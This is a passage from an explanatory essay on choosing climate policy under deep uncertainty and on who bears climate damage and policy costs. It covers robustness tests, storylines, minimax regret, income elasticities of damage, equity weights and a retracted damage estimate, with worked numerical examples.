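*Evaluating the distributional fairness of alternative adaptation policies* (Jafino, Kwakkel and Klijn, 2022) tested policies for rice farming across many futures and reported who would gain in An Giang and Dong Thap, two provinces in Vietnam's upper Mekong delta. High dikes there keep out the monsoon flood, so farmers can grow three crops a year instead of two. But the dikes also keep out the sediment that feeds the soil, so farmers have to buy more fertiliser, which is harder for small farms.

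The study compared six policies. Four involved either building more high dikes or converting existing ones to low dikes in each of two provinces. The other two were better seed, which makes crops more resilient to flooding, and free fertiliser for farmers far from the river. The researchers generated 1,200 futures by varying the river's flow, dam building upstream in Cambodia, land use, and how far yields in the two weaker growing seasons fall below those in the best one. They tested every policy in every future, making 7,200 runs, and estimated farm profits in 23 districts up to 2050 in each run.

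They then ranked the policies by seven moral principles, one of which was a mixture of two others. For each of the other six, the table shows which policy came first in a baseline future and how often that policy came first across all 1,200 futures.

| Principle | Best policy in the baseline future | Share of all futures in which it ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total profit | Low dikes in Dong Thap | 53% |
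| Extra weight for worse-off districts | Low dikes in Dong Thap | 61% |
| Most districts above a sufficient profit | Low dikes in Dong Thap | 60% |
| Least envy, counting the gaps between all pairs of districts | Low dikes in Dong Thap | 56% |
| Smallest gap between the best-off and worst-off districts | Low dikes in An Giang | 35% |
| Highest profit in the worst-off district | Fertiliser subsidy | 38% |

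Jafino and colleagues conclude that low dikes in Dong Thap are the most robust policy across futures and principles. Yet in the baseline future, this policy is the second worst for the worst-off district. A government that cared most about that district would choose differently, even if it were certain of the baseline future.

Counting first places is also a weak test of robustness, as the regret table showed. By total profit, low dikes in Dong Thap came first in 640 futures and the fertiliser subsidy in the other 560. In almost half of those 560, low dikes ranked fifth out of six. The rankings do not show whether fifth place meant losing a little money or a lot, so a regret calculation on the same runs could favour another policy.

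The researchers also searched for futures in which moral principles conflict, much as analysts search for futures in which a policy fails. Rankings by sufficient profit and by least envy were almost unrelated, with a median correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was negative in about 28 percent of futures, concentrated among those in which the summer–autumn crop yields much less than the main one and Cambodia builds a medium number of dams. Officials could watch those two conditions to see when they are likely to face a hard choice between the principles.

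A smaller study of the same provinces, *Accounting for Multisectoral Dynamics in Supporting Equitable Adaptation Planning* (Jafino, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2021), compared four options in 12 futures. Dam building had the largest effect on which districts gained and which lost. The difference between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 mattered little, because the river's yearly peak flow is similar under both until 2050. For this decision, information about Cambodian dam building would be more useful than a better emissions forecast. That may not hold for decisions with a longer horizon, or for decisions about the coast, where sea level matters more.

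### Storylines

For many regions, climate models disagree even about whether rainfall will rise or fall. Shepherd (2019), in *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information*, explains that scientists are confident about changes that follow directly from heat, such as rising seas and moister air, but much less confident about changes in winds and storm tracks, which largely determine regional rainfall. Averaging the models can hide their disagreement. If one credible model projects 20 percent more winter rain and another projects 20 percent less, the average is no change, and a reservoir manager who plans for no change is unprepared for either outcome.

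Shepherd argues that the useful question for regional decisions is what particular actions would achieve across a range of plausible futures, since scientists often cannot say with confidence what will happen. Analysts can describe those futures as storylines, which are physically consistent courses of events, without assigning them probabilities.

Shepherd's example is winter drying around the Mediterranean, which depends partly on how wind patterns change. The figures are reductions in rainfall in millimetres a day.

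| Storyline | Drying at 1.5 °C of global warming | Drying at 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| High impact | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Drying is usually reported as a range, here 0.04 to 0.15 at 1.5 °C and 0.05 to 0.20 at 2 °C. Within each storyline, the extra half degree increases the drying by a quarter to a third. The overlap between the ranges can hide this difference because each range covers different possible wind patterns, while whichever pattern turns out to be right would apply at both levels of warming. Uncertainty that affects both options equally cancels when they are compared, as the first model's errors did when the minister compared policies A and B.

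Shepherd and Sobel (2019), in *Prediction and Uncertainty*, compare storylines to the stress tests used in finance. Their example is a set of temperature measurements from three nights in southern Holland, when some neighbourhoods stayed much hotter than others. The hottest are often the poorest, with less green space and denser building. A city can use such measurements to decide where to plant trees without forecasting how often heatwaves will come.

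Storylines are harder to use for deciding how much to spend. If the trees cost $10 million and prevent $1 million of harm in each severe heatwave, the city needs to know whether to expect more than ten such heatwaves during the trees' lifetime. Shepherd accepts that analysts can attach probabilities to storylines where there is a scientific basis for them, and that past observations can show how often natural variations in the climate occur. He acknowledges that choosing storylines is subjective, but argues that probabilities taken from a collection of models are subjective too, and less openly so. His argument is persuasive for wind patterns, on which the models disagree for reasons nobody has resolved.

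### Partial identification

Manski reaches a similar position from statistics. A quantity is partially identified when the data and credible assumptions narrow it to a range but not a single number. Suppose a ministry asks 1,000 households whether they would insulate their homes if they received a grant. Only 600 answer, and 300 of them say yes. If none of the other 400 would insulate, the true share is 30 percent, and if all of them would, it is 70 percent. Asking a million households would not narrow the range if 40 percent still didn't answer. The ministry could assume that the households that didn't answer resemble those that did and report 50 percent, but that precision would come entirely from the assumption.

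According to Manski, climate models are partially identified in this sense because the historical record is not enough to determine which of several dozen is best. Modellers often combine them into one projection, partly because the average tends to match past climate better than a typical single model does. Manski points out that this can follow from algebra alone. If the true warming is 3 °C and two models give 4 °C and 6 °C, their average of 5 °C has a squared error of 4, while the models' own squared errors average 5. The average's smaller error is not evidence of skill, and the 4 °C model is still closer to the true value.

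In a 2021 study, Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio proposed keeping all the credible models. They treated each as possibly correct and used a cost-benefit model to choose a policy by minimax regret.

When a decision-maker can divide resources between options, minimax regret often favours a mixture. Suppose a government is subsidising two technologies. Each $1,000 spent on A saves between 30 and 60 tonnes of CO2, and each $1,000 spent on B saves between 20 and 90. Spending everything on A risks a regret of 60 tonnes per $1,000, if A saves 30 and B would have saved 90. Spending everything on B risks a regret of 40. In Manski's formula, the share for B is the first of these regrets divided by their sum:

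share for B = 60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 60%

This split reduces the largest regret to 24 tonnes, whichever technology proves better. Under the maximin rule, all the money would go to A, because A's worst result is better than B's. The calculation assumes that each technology's savings per dollar stay the same however much is spent on it.

Manski concedes that a government using these rules can call its choice reasonable but not optimal. He considers this more honest than picking one model and claiming an optimum that depends on it.

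### Hidden probabilities and irrelevant options

Critics can object that analysts implicitly assign probabilities when they choose which futures to include. Leaving the severe future out of the regret table had the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Hopster adds that human imagination is limited and biased, so the futures analysts think of may differ from those that are possible.

The objection is correct, but it is weaker against minimax regret than against counting. Minimax regret only requires the analyst to decide whether a future is credible enough to include. Replacing the severe future with ten identical copies would leave each pathway's largest regret unchanged, but if the government counted how often each pathway came first, the fast pathway would now be best in 10 futures out of 12. The shares in the Mekong study likewise depend on how the researchers sampled the futures.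 Deciding which futures to include can still be contentious, as it was when the CMIP7 designers had to decide which emissions scenarios were plausible.

Another weakness of regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose a lobby group asks the government to add a fourth option, scrapping all climate policy. This would gain 3 percent of income in the mild future, but lose 12 percent in the middling one and 30 percent in the severe one.

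| Pathway | Largest regret with three options | Largest regret with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 6 |
| Fast | 5 | 10 |
| Flexible | 2 | 7 |
| Scrap all policy | – | 21 |

Scrapping all policy has by far the largest regret, so the government rejects it. But adding that option has made the slow pathway look better than the flexible one, although the losses on both have not changed, because the government now measures every pathway in the mild future against a gain of 3. Counting a missed gain as a loss is reasonable if the option was really available, but it gives lobbyists a reason to propose reckless options. The government can protect itself by agreeing on a list of serious options before anyone calculates regret, and by checking whether the answer changes when it removes one.

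A third objection is that rough probabilities might work just as well. Hopster reports that some philosophers, including John Broome, advise decision-makers to estimate the probabilities as well as they can and choose the option with the best expected result. Critics reply that under deep uncertainty this produces false precision, or paralysis when experts cannot agree on the estimates.

The regret table supports Broome's advice to some extent. If the mild and middling futures are equally likely, the flexible pathway has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of the severe future is between about 17 and 71 percent. A minister who puts that chance at 20 percent and an opponent who puts it at 60 percent would both choose the flexible pathway, without having to agree on the chance. And if everyone put it at 1 percent, minimax regret would be a poor rule, because it would still select the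 flexible pathway, with an expected loss of about 5, over the slow one, with about 4.

The choice is harder when the two politicians' estimates fall on opposite sides of a threshold, because they then prefer different pathways. If the opponent puts the chance of the severe future at 10 percent, the expected loss by the opponent's own estimate is 5.1 percent of income for the slow pathway and 5.5 percent for the flexible one. But the difference is only 0.4 percent of income, so accepting the flexible pathway may be better for the opponent than arguing about the probability for several more years.

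## Estimating who bears the harms and costs of each pathway

The regret table gave the losses on each pathway as a share of national income but did not show how they were divided among households. Emmerling, Andreoni and colleagues (2024) point out in *A multi-model assessment of inequality and climate change* that no scenario in the AR6 database reports a measure of economic inequality. An analyst who wants one has to extend the calculation from global warming to the incomes of particular groups.

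### From global warming to a regional loss

The analyst first chooses the groups to compare, and choosing too few hides much of the inequality. The usual summary measure of inequality is the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it. In *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015) first calculated the index for the world by dividing it into 12 regions and giving everyone the average income of their region. A farm labourer and a software executive in India therefore counted as having the same income, and the index was 55. When they split each region into five income groups, it rose to 65.

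Modellers next convert global warming into regional warming. Land warms faster than the ocean, and the Arctic faster than the tropics, so they usually multiply the global figure by a coefficient for each place, taken from climate models. Suppose a region warms 1.25 times as much as the world. It would warm by 4 °C on a weak pathway with 3.2 °C of global warming, and by 2 °C on a strong pathway with 1.6 °C.

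A damage function then converts the region's warming, T, into lost income. The figures here are invented, but the shape is common:

percentage of income lost = 0.25 × T + 0.25 × T²

The region loses 5 percent of its income on the weak pathway and 1.5 percent on the strong one. Many studies stop here.

### Dividing the loss by income

Dennig and colleagues divide a region's loss among income groups with a single number, the income elasticity of damage, written ξ (the Greek letter xi). Each group's share of the damage is proportional to its income raised to the power ξ. For groups with equal numbers of people:

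group's loss = total loss × (group's income)^ξ ÷ (sum of every group's income^ξ)

Suppose the region has an income of 100, of which the poor third receives 10, the middle third 30 and the rich third 60. The Gini index is 33.3 before any damage. The table shows four ways to divide the weak pathway's loss of 5.

| ξ | Poor group loses | Middle group loses | Rich group loses | Gini index afterwards |
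|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (5%) | 1.50 (5%) | 3.00 (5%) | 33.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 (8.5%) | 1.65 (5.5%) | 2.50 (4.2%) | 33.9 |
| 0 | 1.67 (17%) | 1.67 (6%) | 1.67 (3%) | 35.1 |
| −1 | 3.33 (33%) | 1.11 (4%) | 0.56 (1%) | 37.0 |

With ξ = 1, everyone loses the same percentage. With ξ = 0, everyone loses the same amount of money, as might happen if the price of rice rose and every household bought the same quantity. With ξ = −1, the shares are in the ratio 1/10 to 1/30 to 1/60, so the poor group bears two-thirds of the loss. A flood could have this effect if it destroyed houses on cheap land by the river and spared those on the hill.

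There is little evidence on the true value. In 2015 Dennig and colleagues could cite little more than a figure of 0.4 for damage from tropical storms. More recent work, including by Emmerling and colleagues, often uses an average of about 0.6, which comes from a statistical study of incomes within countries.

Elasticities can refer to different quantities, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026) divides global damage between countries by a similar rule, with an elasticity of −0.36. If that figure describes the percentage of income lost, as is usual in models of this type, it corresponds to a ξ of 0.64, because the amount lost is the percentage multiplied by income. Treating −0.36 as ξ would imply that poor countries lose more money than rich ones.

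Changing the elasticity can greatly alter how harm is distributed among countries while barely changing the total. In *National social cost of carbon* (2025), which uses the FUND model, a negative elasticity shifts harm towards low-income countries but raises the worldwide harm from one more tonne of CO2 only from $8.40 to $8.90.

### Adding the cost of cuts, taxes and payments

The strong pathway avoids most of the damage, but cutting emissions costs money. A least-cost model has already determined how much each region spends. Within the region, the analyst divides the cost by income, with an elasticity of its own. Young-Brun, Dennig and colleagues (2025), in *Within-country inequality and the shaping of a just global climate policy*, let this elasticity fall as countries get richer:

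elasticity of cost = 3.22 − 0.22 × ln(income per person in dollars)

The formula gives about 1.35 for a country with an average income of $5,000 and 0.84 for one with $50,000. In the poorer country, the better-off pay more than their share of the cost because the poorest people buy little fuel or electricity. In the richer country, poor households pay more than their share because they spend a larger part of their income on energy.

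Suppose the cuts cost the example region 2, and the groups pay in proportion to their incomes. A carbon tax also raises 3, again in proportion to income, and the government returns the money in equal payments of 1 to each group. With ξ = 0, the incomes are:

| | Poor | Middle | Rich | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before damage and policy | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Weak pathway, after damage | 8.3 | 28.3 | 58.3 | 95 |
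| Strong pathway, after damage | 9.5 | 29.5 | 59.5 | 98.5 |
| Strong pathway, after damage and the cost of cuts | 9.3 | 28.9 | 58.3 | 96.5 |
| Strong pathway, after the tax and equal payments as well | 10.0 | 29.0 | 57.5 | 96.5 |

The poor group ends with the income it started with, although the region is 3.5 poorer overall. The tax and the payments don't change the total, so a model that reports only totals would show no difference between the last two rows.

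### A higher recommended carbon price

Dennig and colleagues added the ξ rule to RICE, a 12-region version of the cost-benefit model DICE, and named the result NICE. It splits each region's population into fifths by income. It keeps each region's damage function from RICE and changes only how the damage is divided among those fifths. As a cost-benefit model, NICE calculates the best carbon price itself.

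The best carbon price depended on ξ, which sets how damage is divided within regions. With ξ = 1, the price was almost the same as in a model with no inequality inside regions. With ξ = 0 it was much higher, and with ξ = −1 it was higher still, close to the price that RICE gives with the assumptions of the Stern Review. That report, written by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British government in 2006, counted future people's welfare almost as heavily as that of people alive today. William Nordhaus, who created RICE, discounted future welfare by 1.5 percent a year, and the difference between the two approaches is a well-known dispute in climate economics. Changing how damage was divided within regions moved the price about as far as switching from Nordhaus's assumptions to Stern's.

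The price rises because a dollar is worth more to a poorer person in the model. In RICE, average incomes keep growing even without climate policy, so the future victims of warming look rich and their losses count for less. NICE shows that some of them may be poor. With ξ = −1 and no policy, the poorest fifth of people in Africa hardly benefit from growth, or benefit at first and later lose those gains. Even RICE's recommended carbon price does not make them better off over time. Under NICE's recommended price, the poorest fifth in every region get richer.

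A government could object that taxing the rich and giving the money to the poor would be simpler. Dennig and colleagues tested this by adding a flat consumption tax that, in their model, was returned to everyone in equal amounts and did no harm to the economy. Every region would have to set the tax at 65 percent permanently to bring the carbon price for ξ = 0 back down to the RICE level. No amount of foreign aid from the four richest regions to the other eight could lower the price that far, because the model spread the aid equally over rich and poor recipients.

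The result also depends on who pays for the cuts. Dennig and colleagues assumed that everyone pays in proportion to income, and they note that the best carbon price would be lower if the poor paid a larger share of their income than the rich. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) similarly finds that, without transfers between countries, accounting for inequality between regions can raise or lower the best carbon price, depending on whether poor regions lose more from warming or from the cost of preventing it. In the RICE model, accounting for this inequality leads to lower emissions.

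### Eight models compared

Emmerling and colleagues tested whether such results hold across models. They ran eight models of four types and measured inequality within ten large countries, ranging from India and South Africa to Japan and the United States. In their reference scenario, without ambitious climate policy, warming reaches about 2.75 °C by 2100. In their Paris scenario, every country charges the same carbon price, countries transfer no money to one another, and the world emits no more than 650 Gt of CO2 from 2020 onwards.

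They ran the Paris scenario with two uses of the carbon revenue. In one, governments return the money in a way meant to leave its distribution unchanged. In the other, each country pays all its residents the same amount. The table gives the median change in the Gini index, in points, compared with a world without climate damage or climate policy.

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No climate policy | 0 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
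| Paris scenario, neutral return of revenue | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Paris scenario, equal payments | −2.4 | −0.7 | +0.1 |

Without policy, climate damage raises inequality by 1.4 points by 2100. For comparison, the 5 percent loss in the three-group example raised it by 1.8 points when ξ was 0. The Paris scenario avoids one point of the rise by 2100 but increases inequality very slightly in 2030.

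Equal payments have a much larger effect at first. They lower the index by 2.4 points in 2030, though the figure in the paper's abstract is almost two. The index falls most in India and South Africa, because the poorest people there have so little that even a small payment makes a difference. The effect fades as countries emit less and the tax raises less money.

Nearly all of the 2.4-point improvement in 2030 comes from collecting money roughly in proportion to income and paying it out equally, since avoided climate damage is close to zero that early. A government could get much the same result by taxing something else. The contribution of climate policy itself to equality is the one-point difference in 2100.

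The agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it looks. In six of the seven models that run to 2100, climate damage increases inequality. It has no effect in the seventh, NICE, because the study ran it with proportional damage (ξ = 1). Only three of the seven have their own method for dividing damage within countries. Emmerling and colleagues added the damage to the other four afterwards, using the same statistical estimate for all of them, so four of the six models that agree share the assumption that most affects the result.

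### Estimates for almost every country

None of those ten countries is among the world's poorest. Young-Brun and colleagues extended NICE to 179 countries, each with ten income groups, and compared several ways of using carbon revenue on a 2 °C pathway.

The largest gain in global welfare came from pooling all carbon revenue and paying everyone the same amount. The poorest half of people in low-income countries would be about $430 a year better off in 2030, but the poorest half in rich countries would lose slightly, and up to 2.25 percent of world output would have to cross borders. A more modest scheme would use a loss-and-damage fund to compensate low-income countries for their climate damage, and each government would share out the rest of its carbon revenue at home. The poorest half in low-income countries would then gain about $190, and the poorest half in rich countries would also gain.

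The fund would need about $100 billion in 2030 (5 percent of carbon revenue) and $500 billion in 2050 (15 percent). Later in the century it would need all the revenue, because damage grows while emissions and the revenue from taxing them disappear. If the fund also covered lower-middle-income countries, the money would run short within a few decades. Young-Brun and colleagues assume that governments can deliver payments to the poorest people at negligible cost, though they accept that this may be difficult in the least developed countries.

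Carbon tax revenue can be returned through equal payments or through cuts in taxes on wages. *The Equity and Efficiency of Carbon Taxation* (Méjean, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using four models. Equal payments usually did more for the poor, but the gap narrowed once the models allowed for changes in the share of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. An analysis based only on what households buy would miss this effect, because the policy also changes what they earn.

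Countries that own fossil fuels face another kind of cost. *A world map of climate policy* (2026), a summary by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) of its own study, covers how climate policy affects national assets in 169 countries. The countries highly vulnerable to the end of oil, gas and coal produce only 6 percent of world output, so their losses would barely change a global average, however severe they were for the people living there.

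### Where the estimates are weakest

Each step in the calculation adds error, starting with regional climate. Stainforth and Calel warn in *New priorities for climate science and climate economics in the 2020s* that regional and global errors in global climate models are often larger than the changes the models are meant to simulate. A model might be 3 °C too cold in a place where it projects 2 °C of warming. A constant error cancels when the analyst subtracts today's simulated temperature from the future one, but it still matters when damage depends on a threshold, such as the temperature at which maize stops setting grain. Stainforth and Calel say bigger computers may not solve the problem, because nobody has established what limits the models' accuracy.

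Even when the yearly average is right, estimates of economic damage depend on how warming is spread over the year. Analysts usually add the same amount of warming to every day. In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a working paper from November 2026, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner used data from 1,659 regions and let warming differ between seasons. This lowered projected mid-century economic growth by a further 0.052 percentage points a year, about 16 percent of the damage estimated with the usual method.

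The damage function is a bigger source of error, because modellers apply it to temperatures that no modern economy has experienced as a global average. All three functions below give the same loss at 1 °C of warming.

| Damage function | Loss at 1 °C | Loss at 2 °C | Loss at 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × T | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.25 × T + 0.25 × T² | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 0.5 × T³ | 0.5% | 4% | 32% |

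Below 1 °C of warming, the functions differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point, which an analyst could hardly distinguish from the effects of recessions, wars and changes in harvests. At 4 °C, the largest estimated loss is 16 times the smallest.

In *Modeling climate policies* (2013), the philosopher Mathias Frisch argued that modellers had no empirical evidence for some of their central assumptions about how economies respond to warming. He thought the models might be useful as "toy models", but that using them to find the best policy was highly problematic. *The state of macro-energy systems research* (Moglen, Chawla and colleagues, 2023) cites the economist Robert Pindyck among critics who complain that crucial inputs are subjective or arbitrary and that models neglect catastrophic outcomes.

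Economists now have much more data than Frisch did, and they use it to compare growth in the same region in hotter and cooler years. Young-Brun and colleagues calibrate their damage functions to a study of this kind. But these studies measure the effects of a hot year, which differ from those of a hot climate. They may overstate future damage, because a farmer cannot change crops in the middle of one bad summer, though most could over thirty years. They may also understate it, because a farmer can survive one drought by pumping groundwater, but not thirty. Lucas's criticism applies here, because people's behaviour changes once they expect the heat to last. Stainforth and Calel regard the assumptions behind such studies as strong and implausible.

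The results also depend on which kinds of harm the analyst counts. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026), a fact sheet for journalists, lists more than a dozen, from failed harvests to higher insurance premiums, along with some benefits such as lower heating bills. According to the fact sheet, local gains and losses partly reflect activity moving from one place to another and can cancel out in the global total. If rising seas drive a factory from a port to a town inland, the world's output may stay the same even though the port's workers lose their jobs.

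Data are scarcest for the poorest people. Young-Brun and colleagues apply the same ξ of 0.6 in every country because no better estimates exist for most of them. They also measure harm as lost income or consumption, so a family living on $500 a year can never be counted as losing more than $500 a year, even if a flood kills one of its children.

### The retracted estimate

One of the most influential recent damage estimates did not hold up under scrutiny. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a paper in *Nature* that used the past economic growth of regions around the world to project future losses. It projected that climate change would leave global income 19 percent lower by mid-century than it would otherwise be, a loss of about $38 trillion a year. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a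 forum for central banks and supervisors, used the paper to update its scenarios, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

*Nature* published two critiques of the paper in August 2025 (Retraction Watch, 2025). The first concerned the paper's projection of a 62 percent loss for 2100, which was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates. The critics traced the difference to Uzbekistan. Without that country, the estimate was close to the earlier ones. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that Uzbek figures for 1995–1999 were converted at the wrong exchange rate, which created a large, spurious jump in the data between 1999 and 2000.

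In the second critique, Christof Schötz, who also works at PIK, argued that the paper understated its uncertainty. Neighbouring regions tend to boom and slump together, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones. Schötz found that the results were not statistically significant after a proper correction for this.

The authors corrected the Uzbek data and allowed for links between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. Their mid-century estimate fell from 19 to 17 percent, and its likely range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). They said they would submit a new version for peer review. As of August 2026, PIK's page on the original study had no update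 after that plan.

PIK reports that in the revised analysis, as in the original, regions with low incomes and low past emissions suffer most. That would suggest that the finding about who suffers most is more reliable than the estimated size of the loss. But Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores links between distant regions in the same economic zone. If he is right, the true uncertainty range is wider still, and this study may not establish which regions suffer most.

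### Whether a ranking needs an accurate estimate

A sceptic can argue from this that an estimate of who bears the harm is just another forecast, and a worse one than the emissions forecast it is supposed to replace. The three-group example supports this argument. If the total loss on the weak pathway could be anywhere from 2.5 to 10, and ξ anywhere from −1 to 1, the poor group could lose between 2.5 and 67 percent of its income. The top of that range is 27 times the bottom, whereas in the earlier Kaya example the top of the 30-year range for emissions was less than twice the bottom.

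Defenders of distributional estimates can reply that, to choose between pathways, policymakers may only need to know which one leaves a group better off, or roughly by how much. The next table shows how much each group in the example gains if the region follows the strong pathway with equal payments instead of the weak one.

| ξ | Poor | Middle | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.85 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
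| 0 | +1.67 | +0.67 | −0.83 |
| −1 | +2.83 | +0.28 | −1.61 |

The poor group gains in every row, so a minister who cares mainly about that group doesn't need to know ξ. Much of the gain comes from the tax and the payments, which are easier to estimate than damage because they depend on what people buy and earn now. In Young-Brun and colleagues' full model, too, taxes and transfers affect incomes in 2030 far more than avoided damage does.

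The reply fails for the rich group, which gains if ξ is 1 and loses if ξ is 0. A government that needs rich voters' support would therefore want a better estimate of ξ. The reply can also fail for the poor group if the government returns the revenue in proportion to income instead of equally. With ξ = 1 and the straight-line damage function, the strong pathway saves the poor group 0.1 in damage and costs it 0.2 in emission cuts. With ξ = 0, it saves the group 0.33 at the same cost. Whether the poor group gains or loses then depends on the two numbers that analysts know least about.

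Errors that affect both pathways equally do not change their ranking, as with policies A and B, but independent errors can. Suppose an analyst estimates that the poor will lose 8 percent on one pathway and 6 percent on another, and each figure is equally likely to be 3 points too high or too low. If the errors are independent, there is a one-in-four chance that the poor would actually lose less on the first pathway. Independent errors are more likely when the pathways harm people in different ways, for instance if one brings more heat and the other takes farmland for biofuels.

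Sometimes even the direction of an effect is unknown, as with rainfall in many regions, and it can also change over time. In the FUND model, effects on farming and energy use tend to bring relatively large benefits until mid-century, while damage grows later. A ranking for 2040 could therefore be reversed by 2080.

A ranking is also of little use to someone who has to decide how much to pay. Young-Brun and colleagues cite a commentary that puts the world's loss-and-damage needs for 2025 at between $128 billion and $937 billion. With a range that wide, the board of a loss-and-damage fund might still be able to decide which countries to help first, but it could not tell donors how much to contribute.

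## Ranking pathways once the distribution is known

A government that knows how much each group would have on each pathway still has to decide which distribution it prefers. The choice is easy if one pathway is best for everyone. Usually one pathway is better for some groups and another for the rest. The government then needs a rule for judging distributions, because no estimate can settle whether a gain for farm labourers outweighs a loss for factory owners.

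### Five rules and three pathways

Scheifinger, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring patterns of distributional justice in global climate change mitigation scenarios*, work with five rules from moral philosophy:

- A utilitarian rule looks for the largest total well-being.
- A prioritarian rule also adds up well-being, but a gain counts for more the worse off the person who receives it.
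- An egalitarian rule looks for the smallest gaps between people.
- A sufficientarian rule requires everyone to reach some minimum.
- A limitarian rule requires everyone to stay below some maximum.

The rules can disagree even in a small example. Three groups of equal size would have these incomes on three invented pathways:

| Pathway | Poor | Middle | Rich | Total | Sum of logarithms | Gini index |
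|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 40 | 80 | 130 | 10.37 | 35.9 |
| Q | 14 | 38 | 70 | 122 | 10.53 | 30.6 |
| R | 16 | 30 | 60 | 106 | 10.27 | 27.7 |

P has the largest total income. Q has the largest sum of logarithms, a common measure of total well-being. R has the lowest Gini index, and its poor group is better off than under P or Q.

An egalitarian would therefore choose R. But it is strange to care about the gap between groups on its own, because a pathway that gave every group 9 would have a Gini index of zero and leave every group worse off than on P, Q or R. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. It is one reason many people who dislike inequality become prioritarians, who would never prefer that pathway to the other three.

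The two threshold rules work by elimination. A floor of 12 rules out P but doesn't choose between Q and R, while a ceiling of 65 leaves only R. The result depends almost entirely on where the thresholds are set. Raising the floor to 15 would also rule out Q, and raising the ceiling to 75 would allow both Q and R.

R also looks less attractive next to Q than it does alone. Moving from P to Q gives the poor group 4 and takes 12 from the other two groups, while moving from Q to R gives the poor group only 2 more and takes another 18 from the others. Equity weights are meant to specify how much the others should give up for each unit the poor group gains.

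### Where equity weights come from

An extra $100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists represent this with a utility function, which turns income into well-being and flattens out as income rises. With a logarithmic function, the total well-being W of people with incomes y₁, y₂ and so on is:

W = ln(y₁) + ln(y₂) + …

The slope of ln(y) is 1/y, so a small loss of d dollars lowers a person's well-being by about d ÷ y. A loss of $100 costs 0.01 units to someone with an income of $10,000 and 0.002 units to someone with $50,000. The first person has a fifth of the income, and the same loss counts five times. That factor of five is an equity weight. In general:

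weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^η

The exponent η (eta) sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. At η = 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. At η = 1, utility is logarithmic, and a dollar is worth 5 times as much to someone with a fifth of the income. At η = 2, it is worth 25 times as much. A utilitarian chooses η based on how much good a dollar does at different incomes. A prioritarian also gives extra weight to the well-being of the worse-off, which in most models amounts to a higher η.

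In the three-pathway example, P is best if η is below about 0.64, R is best if it is above about 2.05, and Q is best in between. Two ministers who put η at 0.8 and 1.8 would both choose Q, even though they disagree a good deal about how much poverty matters.

The weighted loss also depends on how damage is divided among income groups. In the region from the previous section, with incomes of 10, 30 and 60, the weak pathway caused a loss of 5. If η is 1 and the reference is average income, that loss counts as 5 when every group loses the same percentage, as 8.3 when every group loses the same amount, and as 12.7 when ξ is −1 and the poor bear most of it.

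Analysts can easily misuse the reference income. With a German reference income of $50,000 and η = 1, a $100 loss to a farmer with an income of $2,000 counts as $2,500. A German agency can fairly compare that figure with what a German household would pay to prevent the damage, but not with what an Indian household would pay, unless the agency weights the Indian cost too.

Some regional models weight in the opposite direction, using "Negishi weights" that give more weight to well-being in richer regions, by just enough that a dollar counts the same everywhere. Modellers adopted them to stop the models from recommending very large transfers from rich countries to poor ones. Using them means treating the present distribution of income as if it were right. Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues, in *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate and development*, instead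 weight each person's interests equally. They call this an ethically minimal standard, but it gives very different results from minimising cost.

Adler, Anthoff and colleagues go further in *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon*, using a prioritarian rule to calculate the harm from a tonne of CO2. They also stop discounting the well-being of later generations. These are separate ethical choices, so a reader could accept either one without the other.

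### Which governments use the weights

Germany comes closest to applying equity weights to climate damage. The German Environment Agency includes them in the damage cost per tonne of CO2 that it recommends to public bodies. Its 2024 figures were about €300 a tonne with future well-being discounted by 1 percent a year, and about €880 with no discounting.

The Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, allows income weights but does not use them for carbon. The 2022 edition suggests an η of 1.3, which would make a loss count about eight times as much for someone with a fifth of the income. But British officials base their carbon values on the cost of meeting the country's emissions targets rather than on estimates of climate damage, so there are no damage estimates to weight.

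In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, to let agencies weight costs and benefits by income, with an η of 1.4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to reinstate the 2003 version, under which agencies are supposed to describe who gains and who loses but have no weights to apply.

The British and American values of η both fall well inside the range in which Q is the best pathway. The two governments' methods differ much more in whether they use weights than in how large the weights are.

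### Optimising for different rules

Analysts can also build a rule into a model, which then searches for the pathway that scores best under that rule. JUSTICE, an integrated assessment model from Delft University of Technology, lets analysts change the rule while keeping the economy and climate the same.

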